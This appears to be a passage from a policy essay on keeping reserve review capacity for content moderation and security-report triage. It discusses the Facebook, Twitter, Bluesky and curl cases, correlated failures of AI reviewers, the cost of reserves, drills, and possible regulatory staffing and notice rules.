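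The cases in 2020 and 2021 fit this pattern. More reviewers in the same contractors' offices would not have helped Facebook when lockdowns emptied those offices. A second scanner for private messages would have had the same doubtful legal basis as the first when EU law changed.

Two AI tools may also miss the same flaws, especially if they use the same model. Stenberg links duplicate reports about curl to several people running the same tools. Tools that find the same flaws may also overlap in what they miss, but duplicates alone don't prove this, because unrelated tools would also tend to find the easiest flaws.

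An operator can use test cases to measure how often two tools miss the same harmful actions. If each tool misses 100 of 1,000 harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, about 10 actions will get past both. If 60 do, the second tool adds much less protection than it appears to.

### Kinds of reserve

| Reserve | Main advantage | When it may fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-trained staff | They know the company's rules and tools | A lockdown or layoff affects them too |
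| Contractors on call | They cost little while idle | Other companies need them at the same time |
| Second detection tool | It can start immediately | It shares a supplier, data or legal basis with the first |
| AI reviewers | They can absorb a large surge | The harm is unfamiliar, or the main system uses the same model |
| Power to cut demand | It works without any extra reviewers | Stopping is dangerous, or managers refuse |

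Cross-trained staff are best used to review the most severe harms, where mistakes matter most. Facebook used its full-time employees this way in 2020. But staff who switch to reviewing leave other work undone, and a company can spare only a limited number of people.

On-call contracts can make a larger reserve affordable. Suppose the operator in the sizing example employs reviewers for 1,000 hours a day and pays contractors $5 for each hour on standby, plus $80 for each hour they work. The best reserve rises from 247 hours to about 369, and its average cost falls from $9,900 a day to about $6,600. But a pandemic or a war could lead every platform to call the same contractors at once.

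Cutting demand is the only way to create a reserve without finding more capacity. curl has tried several ways to do this. In February 2026, it stopped paying rewards for reported flaws, and by late October it allowed each contributor only two open code submissions at a time, as Stenberg explained in a weekly email. Since 26 October, it has also asked people to report less severe flaws publicly, so that outsiders can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) concedes that this doesn't reduce the work for each report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw.

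Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, argues that curl can't ignore AI-written reports, because they are typically accurate and some describe real vulnerabilities.

The sender of reports can often control demand more safely than the recipient. Anthropic promises in its disclosure policy to pace its reports to what maintainers can handle. But it plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A short, fixed deadline could make that promise harder to keep if maintainers are already overloaded.

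### Keeping a reserve usable

An on-call list can greatly overstate a reserve. Suppose an operator has 250 hours of reviewing on call. If only 60% of the people answer, and they work at 70% of normal speed, the operator gets the equivalent of 105 normal hours. To get 250, it would need almost 600 hours on call.

Reviewers lose speed and accuracy when they don't practise, and the rules and slang change while they are away. A regular shift in the live queue keeps their skills current. One shift every four weeks would take about 5% of a full-time employee's working time. Test cases mixed into the queue would show whether that is enough. People who may have to review graphic material also need psychological support from the start. Bluesky began offering its moderators counselling only in September 2024, after the surge had started.

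Reserve reviewers' access rights need as much preparation as their training. When Twitter restricted access to its moderation tools in October 2022, most of the trust and safety team were still employed but could do little. Giving hundreds of reserve reviewers permanent access would be risky in a different way, because thieves could steal their accounts and reviewers could browse private data. It is safer to set up the accounts in advance, keep them switched off and let at least two people on duty activate them. Those people shouldn't depend on the same login system as the reviewers being replaced.

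Drills can reveal problems that planners missed. In a realistic drill, the operator switches off its main detection tool or sends one office home, then measures how long the reserve takes to reach a set speed and accuracy. Drills should start with a small share of the traffic, so that a failed one does little harm. Some should happen at night or on a holiday, when the fewest people are available. The operator should count as reserve only the capacity that the drills produced.

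### The case against reserves

The most obvious objection to holding reserve capacity is the cost of idle staff. In the original example, about a fifth of paid hours go unused on an average day. Reviewers can use quiet hours to audit past decisions, label samples or hear appeals, provided they can drop this work when demand rises. If managers come to depend on that work, the company no longer has a reserve.

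Companies are also likely to cut reserves when money is tight, because they can see what a reserve costs but not the harm it prevents. The reserve in the example costs about $3.6 million a year, while much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Capacity for daily fluctuations is easier to justify, since demand exceeds the average on half of all days. Capacity for an emergency such as a lockdown may go unused for years, so cutting it will probably seem efficient until another emergency occurs.

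A stronger objection is that better automation could make reserve staff unnecessary. AI reviewers can handle a surge without the delay of hiring, and they may soon cost so little that an operator can afford far more capacity than it normally needs. If an hour's worth of checking cost $4 instead of $40, the sizing rule would give 386 spare hours instead of 247, for about $1,500 a day.

This is a good reason to keep fewer people idle, but it makes it more important that the reserve doesn't fail along with the main system. If AI does 90% of the reviewing, as Meta plans for some types of content, a fault in the model could remove 900 of every 1,000 hours of review capacity at once. No company would keep enough people idle to replace that. A company would need a second model with different weaknesses, a way to reduce the demand for review, and enough people to handle the most severe cases.

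Automation can also move a shortage to a later step instead of ending it. AI now finds software flaws quickly, but Anthropic identified the bottleneck as people's capacity to assess, report and fix them. An operator that adds a better detection tool without more capacity to act on its alerts may only lengthen the queue of alerts awaiting action.

### Minimum staffing and advance notice

Regulators could stop companies from cutting too far by setting a minimum oversight capacity. A fixed number of reviewers would be easy to check but would soon be out of date. Even a ratio of reviewers to users would have fallen short at Bluesky, where reports per user doubled in a year. A headcount minimum could also force a company to keep people whose work software does better.

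A minimum based on performance would avoid this problem. A regulator could require a company to check a given share of severe cases on time and at a given accuracy, in every language it serves. It could also require the company to show in a yearly drill that it can still do this after losing its largest vendor or its main AI model. The company could then choose its own mix of people and software. This rule would be harder to enforce, because the regulator would need its own test cases to keep companies from choosing easy ones. It should probably apply only to large services, since a small one may not be able to afford a second supplier.

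Requiring advance notice of cuts would be cheaper than holding capacity in reserve. A company that planned to remove, say, a fifth of its reviewers in any language would have to tell its regulator 60 days beforehand and explain what would replace them. The rule would have to cover contractors, who made up 96% of Twitter's moderators when it was sold. Otherwise a company could avoid giving notice by ending a contract instead of dismissing employees.

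The notice period would also give researchers time to measure harm before the cuts, which nobody did language by language at Twitter. But public notice could encourage people to break the rules, as news of Twitter's layoffs may have done. The regulator could instead share the plan confidentially with approved researchers and publish it after the cuts. Companies can't give advance notice of a sudden lockdown or a broken tool, so they would still need a reserve for those.
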